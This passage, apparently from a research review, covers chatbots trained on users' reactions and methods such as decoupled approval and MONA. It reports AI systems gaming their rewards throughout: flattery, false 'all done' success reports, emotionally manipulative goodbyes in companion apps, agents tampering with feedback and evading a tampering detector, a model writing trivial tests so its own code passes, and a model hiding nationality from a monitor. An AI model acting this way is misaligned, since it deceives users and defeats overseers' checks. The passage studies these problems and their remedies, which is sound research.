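A second Meta team works on the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say they aim to increase engagement. They measure how regularly people use the characters (*breadth*) and how much those users talk to them (*depth*). Between July 2024 and April 2025 they released eight versions, each trained partly on conversations with earlier ones. Seven of the eight raised engagement in week-long live tests.

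Despite that aim, they based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. They had tried models that predicted thumbs-ups, continued chats, hearts, thumbs-downs and written feedback, but decided that none was fit to reward the chatbot directly. They used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation only as extra scores for choosing which sampled answers to use as training examples.

The timing of users' reactions affects what the predictor learns. Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over questions. They also give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so it learns to favour flattery. This pattern led Meta AI to say goodbye to people who had just started a conversation.

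The other two reasons concern the conversation around the message. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A predictor can therefore do well by identifying the kind of conversation and making little use of the message itself. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest message did not cause.

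These problems differ from the influence incentive because the user's thanks often have little to do with the message, yet the reward model rewards the message for them. In the booking example, the message does cause the thanks, but not by serving the user well. In both cases, training reinforces something other than good service, and a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell the two apart.

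Version 12 was the only release that did not improve engagement. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the older model's 70.7% of the time, whereas the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, it was only 43.7%. When real people used Version 12, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emoji than most other versions.

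This is *over-optimisation*, as training pushed the policy so far that it reached replies which the reward model rated highly by mistake. Version 12's tricks did not work on people, unlike those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a model learned tricks from a substitute for human judgement that also worked on human evaluators. If Version 12 had learned to steer users into talking more, engagement should have gone up, but it didn't. The episode shows only that the model exploited errors in the reward model. It also isn't a test of training on users' reactions, because the reward came mainly from annotators' preferences.

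Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%, and the three later versions improved engagement again. This limit guards against a reward model that no longer predicts what people do, but not against a policy that raises engagement by exploiting people's weaknesses, because the reward model's predictions would then be correct.

The successful versions are therefore more relevant to steering than the failed one. Version 11 increased depth by 18.2%, and version 14 increased it by 11.2%. Improvements unrelated to steering could explain these gains. Over the whole project, needless refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to under 5%, and the characters became much better at following their instructions. The replies also became more upbeat, and from version 10 the model sometimes sent pictures that nobody had asked for, which probably helped too.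 Steering may also have contributed, but the tests weren't designed to isolate it.

One of the team's side experiments showed that a habit can spread during training without itself being rewarded, so such changes don't necessarily reveal a motive. The team removed all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward their use. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying and exaggerating the style of the earlier messages in each conversation.

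### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

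OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.

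OpenAI names thumbs-up data as one probable contributor among several and calls the whole analysis an early assessment, so it would go too far to say that the data caused the episode. Neither account reports retraining the same model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, which would settle the matter. OpenAI observed that the model was sycophantic and inferred the link to users' reactions. It was well placed to make that inference, since it could see the training process and had little to gain from blaming its own reward.

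Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which looked good but did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trial therefore measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had become better at pleasing people was bound to do well.

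This is the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, and it can select for flattery even if training never rewarded flattery. Flattery could still have arisen in this second way if the thumbs data had been removed from training.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Both measures add a judgement that doesn't depend on users' reactions. The first account also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but Carroll and colleagues' theorem shows that a longer horizon can also give the model an incentive to change the person.

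### One robot, three rewards

These chatbots all learned from reactions that their developers had already collected. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a small talking robot that updated itself after every encounter, much as OpenClaw-RL is meant to learn from live replies. The robot gave directions and chatted with passers-by in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, in more than 1,400 encounters. It chose among six ways of speaking, which combined three speeds with either concise or detailed answers. Its software kept a running estimate of each style's success rate. The robot mostly used the styles that were doing well but occasionally tried the others.

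The researchers ran the robot with three definitions of success. The first required the person to rate the robot at least six out of seven. The second required the encounter to end with thanks or a farewell, and the third required the person to speak at least twice. For the last two, researchers watched by video and voted on whether the robot had succeeded.

With ratings as the reward, the robot settled on normal speed, and concise answers had the highest success rate (63.3%). Rewarding a proper ending also favoured normal, concise speech, though only narrowly. When longer exchanges were rewarded, the robot used slow, concise speech in 42% of encounters and fast, detailed speech in 25%. Fast, detailed speech kept people talking in 60% of the encounters where the robot used it. It never led to a proper ending, but the robot tried it only eight times when proper endings were rewarded.

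Song and colleagues think that detailed answers prolong an encounter and so prevent a clean ending. Their data fit this poorly, because encounters with detailed answers at normal speed ended properly 36% of the time, almost as often as those with concise answers. Many of the differences between the leading styles are also small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the broader result that the same robot in the same mall learned to talk differently depending on which reaction it was rewarded for.

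The robot had little opportunity to steer people in a worrying way. The reward affected how fast and how fully it spoke, but not what it said, so it couldn't learn to flatter or to falsely claim success. A language model trained on the same three rewards could learn to do both, because it can produce any sentence.

### Messages that keep people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, provide the clearest evidence that a chatbot's words can keep people talking when they meant to stop. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. They can also tell when some users are about to leave, because those users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three collections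 of chats, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In each of 1,200 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers examined the companion's next message. In 37% of cases, it used one of six emotional tactics, such as making the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?") or hinting at something the user would miss. In one example, the companion mentions a selfie it has just taken and asks whether the user would like to see it. The rate may be different for people who have known a companion for months, because a language model played the user and the chats were short.

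The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, participants who received a manipulative message engaged up to 14 times as much as those who didn't, though the effect was usually smaller. Some stayed out of curiosity and others because they were angry and wanted to answer back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves.

Pang and colleagues, in one of the earlier studies of continued chatting, could only guess that unfriendly messages provoke people into replying. The angry replies in these experiments show that provocation can work, at least when people are about to leave. Such replies would score well under a reward for any further message but badly under a reward for positive sentiment.

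De Freitas and colleagues therefore observed the apps influencing people under controlled conditions, but they did not show that training on users' replies taught the apps to do it. A developer could have written the tactic into a character's instructions. A model could also have picked it up from fiction, where lovers rarely part with a simple goodbye. Chai had described rewarding its chatbots for continued conversation two years earlier, which suggests a link in its case, but the audit cannot show where any app's messages came from.

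In the final experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say that they would abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A reward based on the user's next reply would not reflect this harm to the companies, because it comes later.

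## Can feedback be separated from the reply the model influenced?

A company can penalise clingy goodbyes once it notices them, but if training still rewards whatever keeps people talking, the model may learn a different tactic, as Williams and colleagues' model did in the booking task. Some remedies change where the score comes from, so that influencing the user no longer raises it. A developer can ask the user about a different message, estimate what the user would have said without the model's influence, or have someone approve the message before anyone sees its effects.

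Researchers developed most of these methods for agents that move objects in a simulated world. Chatbots are a harder case because their actions are messages, and the person who judges a message has to read it first.

### Asking about a different message

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could learn to change the user's preferences to ones that are easy to satisfy.

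One protection is to ask before acting. The assistant describes what it proposes to do, the user scores the proposal, and only then does the assistant act. Even if the action would distort the user's judgement, the score is already in. But this is impractical, because someone has to answer before every step. *Decoupled approval* aims for a similar protection without the wait. Applied to a chatbot, each step of training would work like this:

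1. The policy draws two messages independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. The system sends the first message to the user.
3. The system asks the user to rate the second message.
4. Training makes the second message more or less probable, depending on the rating.

The rating should reflect everything the user expects to follow from the message, so training can be myopic. If a flattering first message puts the user in a generous mood, that mood raises the rating of whichever message comes up for rating, and that message is no more likely than usual to be flattering.

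The proof is short. Let $a$ be the message the system sends and $k$ the message the user rates. Let $\delta(k)$ be the rating an uninfluenced user would give, and $c(a)$ the amount that the sent message adds to any rating. A *policy gradient* algorithm changes the model's parameters by the rating times $\nabla \log \pi(k)$, the direction that makes $k$ more probable. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

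The second term splits into two factors because the policy draws $a$ and $k$ independently. Its last factor is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(k)}{\pi(k)} = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible messages add up to one, so making one message more probable makes others less probable, and these changes average to zero. The sent message's influence is multiplied by this average, so it drops out.

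In the booking example, the model admits the failure in message A, which has a merit of 0.6. It claims success in message B, which has a merit of 0.2 and a lift of 0.6. Suppose the model is equally likely to send either. The user has just read B half the time, so both ratings rise by the average lift of 0.3. A then scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5, so training favours A. If the model sent B more often, both scores would rise and A would still lead by 0.4.

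The cancellation works only on average, so the user's changing mood still adds noise to individual updates. It also works only while the policy stays the same. Suppose a company pools equal amounts of feedback from an old version that sends B 5% of the time and a newer one that sends it 95% of the time. In each version's own data, A scores 0.4 higher than B. But most ratings of B come from users of the newer version, who have usually just read B, while most ratings of A come from users of the older one. So in the pooled data, B averages 0.74 and A averages 0.66.

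Uesato and colleagues found this kind of confounding in a Q-learning version of their method, where the policy changes while the algorithm averages ratings. Their correction gives more weight to a rating when the policy was unlikely to ask for it. In the pooled example, this restores the scores of 0.9 and 0.5. In a test with one good action and one that inflated the ratings, the corrected method favoured the good action for most of training in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15% of runs, and ordinary Q-learning never did.

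### An agent that could move its own score

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor records the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks, so it can give itself a high score without collecting anything. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

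| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic, with approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Myopic, with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate.

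Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval and making training myopic, which together cut tampering from 78% to 18%. The agent trained this way still moved the blocks if its route to the apples took it past them, but it didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second task, where the approval signal came from a network trained to avoid tampering, myopic training cut the rate to 1% even without decoupling. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when an agent's ordinary work regularly puts it in a position to influence its own feedback, as every message does for a chatbot.

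The detector failed in much the same way as the filters for harmful conversations. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In these experiments, the approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, so the ratings were accurate apart from the tampering. The experiments show that decoupling can remove an incentive, but not that people can give good ratings of things an assistant hasn't done. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder than rating things it has done, because the person has to imagine the consequences.

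### When the lie raises only its own rating

The proof assumes that the sent message adds the same amount to every rating. Moving the blocks fits this assumption well because it shifts whatever number they record. Uesato and colleagues say the assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own approval.

Message B is probably one of these. Someone who has read that the table is booked won't look more kindly on every possible message, but will think better of a message that says the table is booked. Let $p$ be how often the model sends B. If sending B raises approval only of B, then B scores $0.2 + 0.6p$ and A stays at 0.6. B overtakes A when

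$$0.2 + 0.6p > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Source of the score | A | B | B wins when |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reaction to the message itself | 0.6 | 0.8 | Always |
| Decoupled, B raises every rating | 0.6 + 0.6p | 0.2 + 0.6p | Never |
| Decoupled, B raises only its own rating | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.6p | p > 2/3 |
| Decoupled, B also lowers A's rating by 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6p | 0.2 + 0.6p | p > 1/3 |

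The last row may be the most realistic. If a user believes the table is booked, a message saying the booking failed will look like a mistake.

A starting model that sends B 1% of the time is safe in all three decoupled cases. B scores only 0.206 when it raises its own rating alone, and training makes it rarer. But if a company has already trained its model on users' thanks and B has reached 80%, switching to decoupled approval would make B more common in the last two cases. So the method can keep a model honest but may fail to correct one that is already dishonest. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that decoupling still works when the policy rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, which fits this calculation. The larger the lift, the rarer B must be for decoupling to work. With a lift of 2 instead of 0.6, training would favor B in the third row once the model sent it more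 than 20% of the time.

Decoupled approval should therefore work better against influence on a user's mood than against false beliefs about the task. The proof requires influence that applies to any answer, such as a compliment that may make someone more generous overall. A false report of success doesn't meet that requirement because it changes how they judge that particular report.

In practice, an app can't get a user's rating of another message without showing it to them, and that message influences them too. If an assistant says "all done" and the app then asks the user to rate "I'm afraid the booking failed", the user would reasonably wonder whether the booking went through. Asking before acting has the same problem, because a user can judge a plan to delete a file before the file is deleted, but can't judge a message without reading it. With either method, the developer also loses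 the main advantage of next-turn reward, which is that users supply it without being asked.

A simulated user could rate the unsent messages instead. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) does something close to this. Its assistant writes several drafts, predicts how the user would respond to each, and shows only one. After the conversation, the researchers ask the simulated user how it would have replied to the discarded drafts, and train the assistant to predict those "counterfactual replies". This fills in the missing feedback, but a simulated user can believe a false "all done" in a discarded draft as readily as in a sent one, so the method doesn't remedy steering, and the paper doesn't present it as a remedy.

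Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model that talks to people, or even to simulated users. The method has existed since 2020, so the lack of tests is probably because it is awkward to apply to conversation.

### Scoring a message as if the user knew better

A second approach keeps the message the user saw but changes the user who judges it. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *path-specific objectives*, the developer first decides which part of the situation is delicate, such as the user's beliefs. Training then rewards an action for all its effects except those that pass through the delicate part. If $Z$ is the user's state of mind and $\bar a$ is some baseline action, the score of action $a$ is

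$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the reward that would follow if the system did $a$ while the user's state of mind developed as it would have after $\bar a$.

Suppose the baseline in the booking example is a plain report of what the booking tool returned. The user then knows that the booking failed, and scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.2, however often the model sends B. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that decoupled approval is a special case in which the baseline is another sample from the model's own policy. This explains the threshold of two thirds, because once the model sends B most of the time, the baseline user has usually just read B.

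The choice of baseline does much of the work, and each option requires some model of the person:

| Baseline | State of mind used for scoring | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What it would be if a trusted system had acted instead | How people respond to the trusted system |
| Natural course | What it would be under an assumed rule of change | How beliefs or tastes usually develop |
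| Fixed state | What it was before the action | What the person thought at the start |

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard a trusted policy as the most principled choice and the other two as rougher substitutes. The baseline must never depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the incentive to steer the user's reply returns.

A fixed state is the easiest to use, and it makes sense for things like political opinions, which a booking assistant shouldn't change. It is less useful for the failed booking, because the user doesn't know whether there is a table before reading the assistant's message, and judging B from that state of mind gives no clear answer. The trusted report works better because it supplies that information.

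To estimate the score, a developer could show some users the booking tool's error next to the message and record their reactions, or give the error to a simulated user. This may be feasible for one exchange about one checkable fact. But Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that for effects that unfold over several steps, the developer can't identify the quantity from experiments alone and must make further assumptions or rely on a simulation. They also note that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

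### Removing the incentive without removing the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. If training treats the person's position as delicate and scores every action as though they were still on the path, pushing them gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

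If the person has already ended up in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent is adapting to a change it didn't cause for its own benefit. In conversation, it could be a serious weakness. Suppose an earlier message falsely convinced the user that the table is booked. If training used the user's current beliefs as a fixed baseline, it would score the next message as if the user went on believing this, and the assistant could lose points for admitting that the table isn't booked. A baseline that supplies the truth avoids the problem, but the developer has to know the truth to build it.

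The researchers' second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, in which an outer loop copies the most successful recommenders. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed recommenders to influence users' loyalty to the service. When the outer loop scored recommenders as if interests had followed a baseline, interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable change in how loyalty developed. All three baselines gave similar results, though the "trusted" policy, which picked articles at random, did slightly better. In the long run, this scoring method worked better than context swapping, which slowed the drift at first but later increased it.

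Users' interests still drifted, as they do in this simulation even when a recommender chooses every article at random. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require the delicate state to be *stable*, a condition that earlier proposals had left unstated. A state is stable if a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do much damage. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. This argument is weaker for someone who talks mostly to a chatbot.

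Blocking a path removes the reward for helpful influence as well as harmful influence. An AI tutor helps mainly by changing what a pupil believes. If training scores the tutor as though the pupil had learned nothing, good teaching scores no higher than bad teaching. To avoid this, the developer would have to treat beliefs about the tutor's work as delicate but not beliefs about algebra, though one sentence can change both. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice, and that dividing the world into separate variables is also difficult.

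### What would the user have taught an honest assistant?

The methods so far concern one judgement at a time, but a user's feedback can also change the standard used to judge later messages, for example when a company retrains its reward model on new replies. To keep a system from steering that process, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call for *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the standard the system expects to end up with doesn't depend on its own actions.

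One version, *direct learning*, treats what the user wants as a hidden fact and the user's replies as evidence about it. The system is rewarded for serving those wishes, so a pleasant reply adds no reward by itself. Under the researchers' assumptions, the system's only incentive to influence a reply is to make it more informative.

Suppose an assistant is 50% sure that a user likes detailed answers, and it asks, "You liked all that detail, didn't you?" If 90% of people who like detail would say yes, but so would 80% of those who don't, a yes raises the assistant's confidence only to 53%. If a neutral question would get a yes from 90% of people who like detail and 20% of those who don't, a yes would raise the assistant's confidence to 82%, so the neutral question is more useful.

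Those percentages are hard to set because the user's real wishes are never visible. The system can't learn from data alone how replies relate to those wishes, so a designer has to specify the relationship. If the designer assumes that people answer every question as they would a neutral one, the system will also treat a yes to the leading question as strong evidence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that a common assumption, that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, doesn't describe feedback that the system has distorted.

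The other version, the *counterfactual reward function*, doesn't require the designer to specify this relationship by hand. Instead, the designer picks a safe policy that hardly influences anyone and doesn't change during training. The system predicts what standard the user's feedback would have produced under the safe policy, and earns reward by that standard for what it actually does. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The system works out that the user would then have changed the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

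For a chatbot, the safe policy might ask a neutral question or report results without comment. To predict the resulting feedback, the system needs a model of how users respond to such messages, and users must respond the same way in the imagined conversation as in real ones. A company could collect data for this model by letting the safe policy handle a small random share of conversations, though those users would get a duller assistant.

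Even a perfect standard isn't enough if the system can hide the facts needed to apply it. The user in the booking example wants a table for four throughout, so the uninfluenced standard is "book a table for four". By that standard, Message B earns no reward if the score depends on the restaurant's records, but it still can if the score depends on what the user says happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They suggest, among other things, basing the reward on the system's own best estimate of the situation instead of the latest observation. The assistant has received the booking tool's error message, so its estimate should include the failure. But the developer would need a reliable way to read that estimate from the model.

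The guarantees also assume that feedback affects only the standard, which is false in conversation. A user who writes "Put them back, I need everyone" is both judging the last message and giving an instruction for the next one. Kasirzadeh and Evans raised a similar objection for recommender systems.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. A system that gains from information may seek it too aggressively, for instance by interrogating the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction because the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, a user might ask for a formal letter of complaint, read the draft and realise that it sounds pompous. An assistant following the safe policy would have asked about tone, and the user would have said "formal". The counterfactual standard therefore keeps rewarding formal letters, even though the user learned something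 about their own taste by reading one.

No published work appears to have tested path-specific objectives or counterfactual reward functions on a language model that learns from users' replies. The closest work on language models addresses influence in the opposite direction, protecting a model's answers from pressure by the user. *Resist and Update* (2026) identifies parts of a model's internal activity that carry its answer, its confidence and its caveats. It estimates what these would be if the prompt contained no pressure, then holds them close to those values while the model answers. The model resisted pressure but still changed its answers in response to evidence. The effect appeared in three model families and carried over to a sycophancy test.

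This is encouraging because the method separated pressure from evidence, which counterfactual feedback also needs to do. But the researchers could run the model again without the pressure, which isn't possible with a user who has already read the message.

### Approval before the reply

MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) would replace the user's reaction with an overseer's advance judgement of each step. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

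Unlike the other methods, MONA has been tested on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and Gemini earned reward when its program passed them. Gemini therefore helped determine how its own program would be judged, much as an assistant influences its feedback when it chooses the question its user will answer.

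With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a program that passed the model's tests also reinforced writing easy tests. After about 500 training steps, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but the program's later success did not reinforce the tests it had written. It scored lower than the first model on its own tests and higher on tests the researchers had held back, and its program sorted the list.

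In both cases, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this because the model would otherwise have been too good at the task for training to improve it. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what the model explored.

In the loan task, the model first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality. The applicant's finances predicted the decision counted as correct 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, which it could do only by conveying nationality in the rewritten application. A monitor that checked the rewritten applications gave both models penalties of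 less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the penalties alone would not have revealed the difference.

The third test used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original researchers' released data. An ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA exploited the camera in 0% of games and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed that behavior.

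The researchers had calculated that near-perfect approval from an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with two small models that had learned to predict good behaviour and cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably not had time to learn the task. Its lack of cheating therefore isn't strong evidence that learned approval is safe.

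### Approval in a conversation

In a chat, the overseer would read the conversation and judge the assistant's message without seeing the user's answer. It would mark message B down if it could also see the booking tool's error, but if it could see only the message, B might fool it as easily as it fools the user. Most of the protection against a false "all done" would therefore come from what the overseer knows.

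What the overseer predicts also matters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank possible sources of approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive one, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the assistant carries on. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

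A reward model that predicts users' reactions can still reinforce cheating, even though it gives its score before the user replies. The researchers describe a similar case, in which an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so help to reinforce the cheating. A reward model that has learned how people respond to cheerful claims will likewise predict thanks for message B. The overseer has to predict whether the message will be useful, which is different from whether the user will like it.

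MONA also limits performance, because a system trained this way won't learn a strategy that works for reasons its overseer can't see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA can still improve on an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do after each action. They intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking.

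For a chatbot, the more ordinary loss is the training signal from users' corrections. When the assistant reported that it had left fourteen people off a merged list, the user replied, "Yes, put them back, I need everyone." The assistant can still act on that reply in its next message, but under MONA the reply can't lower the score of the message that reported the omission, or of the work before it. If the overseer thinks that dropping entries without an email address is sensible, training will keep rewarding it no matter how many users object.

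The developer could, and probably should, use such complaints to retrain the overseer, since they hold most of the useful information in users' replies. But this would let the model influence its own feedback again, though more slowly. Users who read "I left out fourteen entries" can object, while many of those who read "All merged and ready to use!" won't find out that entries are missing until the invitations have gone out. An overseer trained on their replies could learn that the second message draws fewer complaints.

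## Which other safeguards let a model learn from replies, and how well do they work?

Few developers will want to stop training on users' replies, so researchers have also looked for ways to reduce what a model gains by steering them. Safety data, filters, varied simulators, Reflection's graders and Meta's limit on optimisation all restrict what the model learns to write. A developer can also interpret the reply differently during training.

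### A reader that waits for a clear verdict

OpenClaw-RL's judge counts a model's response as a success if the user thanks it or moves on. In experiments from November 2026, Kongsilp tested how much damage misread replies can do when a model learns from its users every night.

A small Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful, and it was regularly tested on tasks it had never trained on. Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times, mostly for two weeks but sometimes for up to a year. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product and buys it.

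When the model's attempts were scored by the true outcome, its average exam score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 63 in two weeks. When the model judged its own attempts, the average reached 55 within a week and then fell to 27. Giving it the user's words as well didn't help. In year-long runs with those words included, the average peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate small model whose only input was the user's request, next move and words. This small model was frozen, so nothing the assistant learned could change it. It also never received the assistant's text, so a note addressed to it couldn't reach it.

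The reader's second version failed when the simulated shoppers reacted more like people, who often thank an assistant for a failed attempt. Three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up and the reader mistook this for success. In one of these conversations, the assistant had bought nothing and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving, which the reader gave its top score.

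The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If the user is sarcastic, says nothing, moves on or only thanks the assistant for its effort, the assistant learns nothing from the reaction. On recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs judged by the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on a single give-up on its first night.

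Because the new reader was more cautious, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%, and the assistant got about two lessons a day instead of twenty. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons came from real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The obvious explanation is the shortage of lessons, but some earlier runs had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer.

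The danger is probably smaller than it appears here, and the cure less effective. In WebShop, the model learned almost nothing except to finish a purchase, which it did on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes. The products it bought didn't match the requests any better. A model with one simple habit to gain or lose can collapse more suddenly than one with many skills. Kongsilp also built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and the third reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the misread give-ups.

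### When the customer cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the company's database. The reader interpreted these customers correctly, because their thanks were sincere. Yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. In one, the customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

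A larger assistant, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of exam tasks before training on customers' reactions and 4% after 30 days. Customers thanking it for failed tasks can't explain the whole drop, because assistants trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the two results could be chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, which both kinds of assistant practised. By the end, those trained on true outcomes completed 35% of these tasks, and those trained on customers' reactions completed 2%.

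Reading replies strictly therefore corrects mistakes about what users mean, but it can't supply information they don't have. It may also encourage the model to ask questions such as "Happy with that?", because if only explicit approval counts, asking can turn a silent customer into one who says "Yes, perfect." The false booking report ended with that question. Kongsilp didn't test for this incentive.

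Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and suggests learning from what people do as well as what they say. For example, someone may thank an assistant for the wrong shoes and then return them. Returns and cancellations aren't softened by politeness and can reveal problems that the user missed at first, but they arrive late. A model can also influence actions, as when the companion apps kept people chatting after they had said goodbye.

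### Using the reply as information

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026) avoids turning the reply into a score. Let $x$ be the conversation, $y$ the model's message and $o$ the user's reply. The method gives the same model the conversation again, this time with the reply attached as a "future user message", and checks how the probability of each token in the original message changes:

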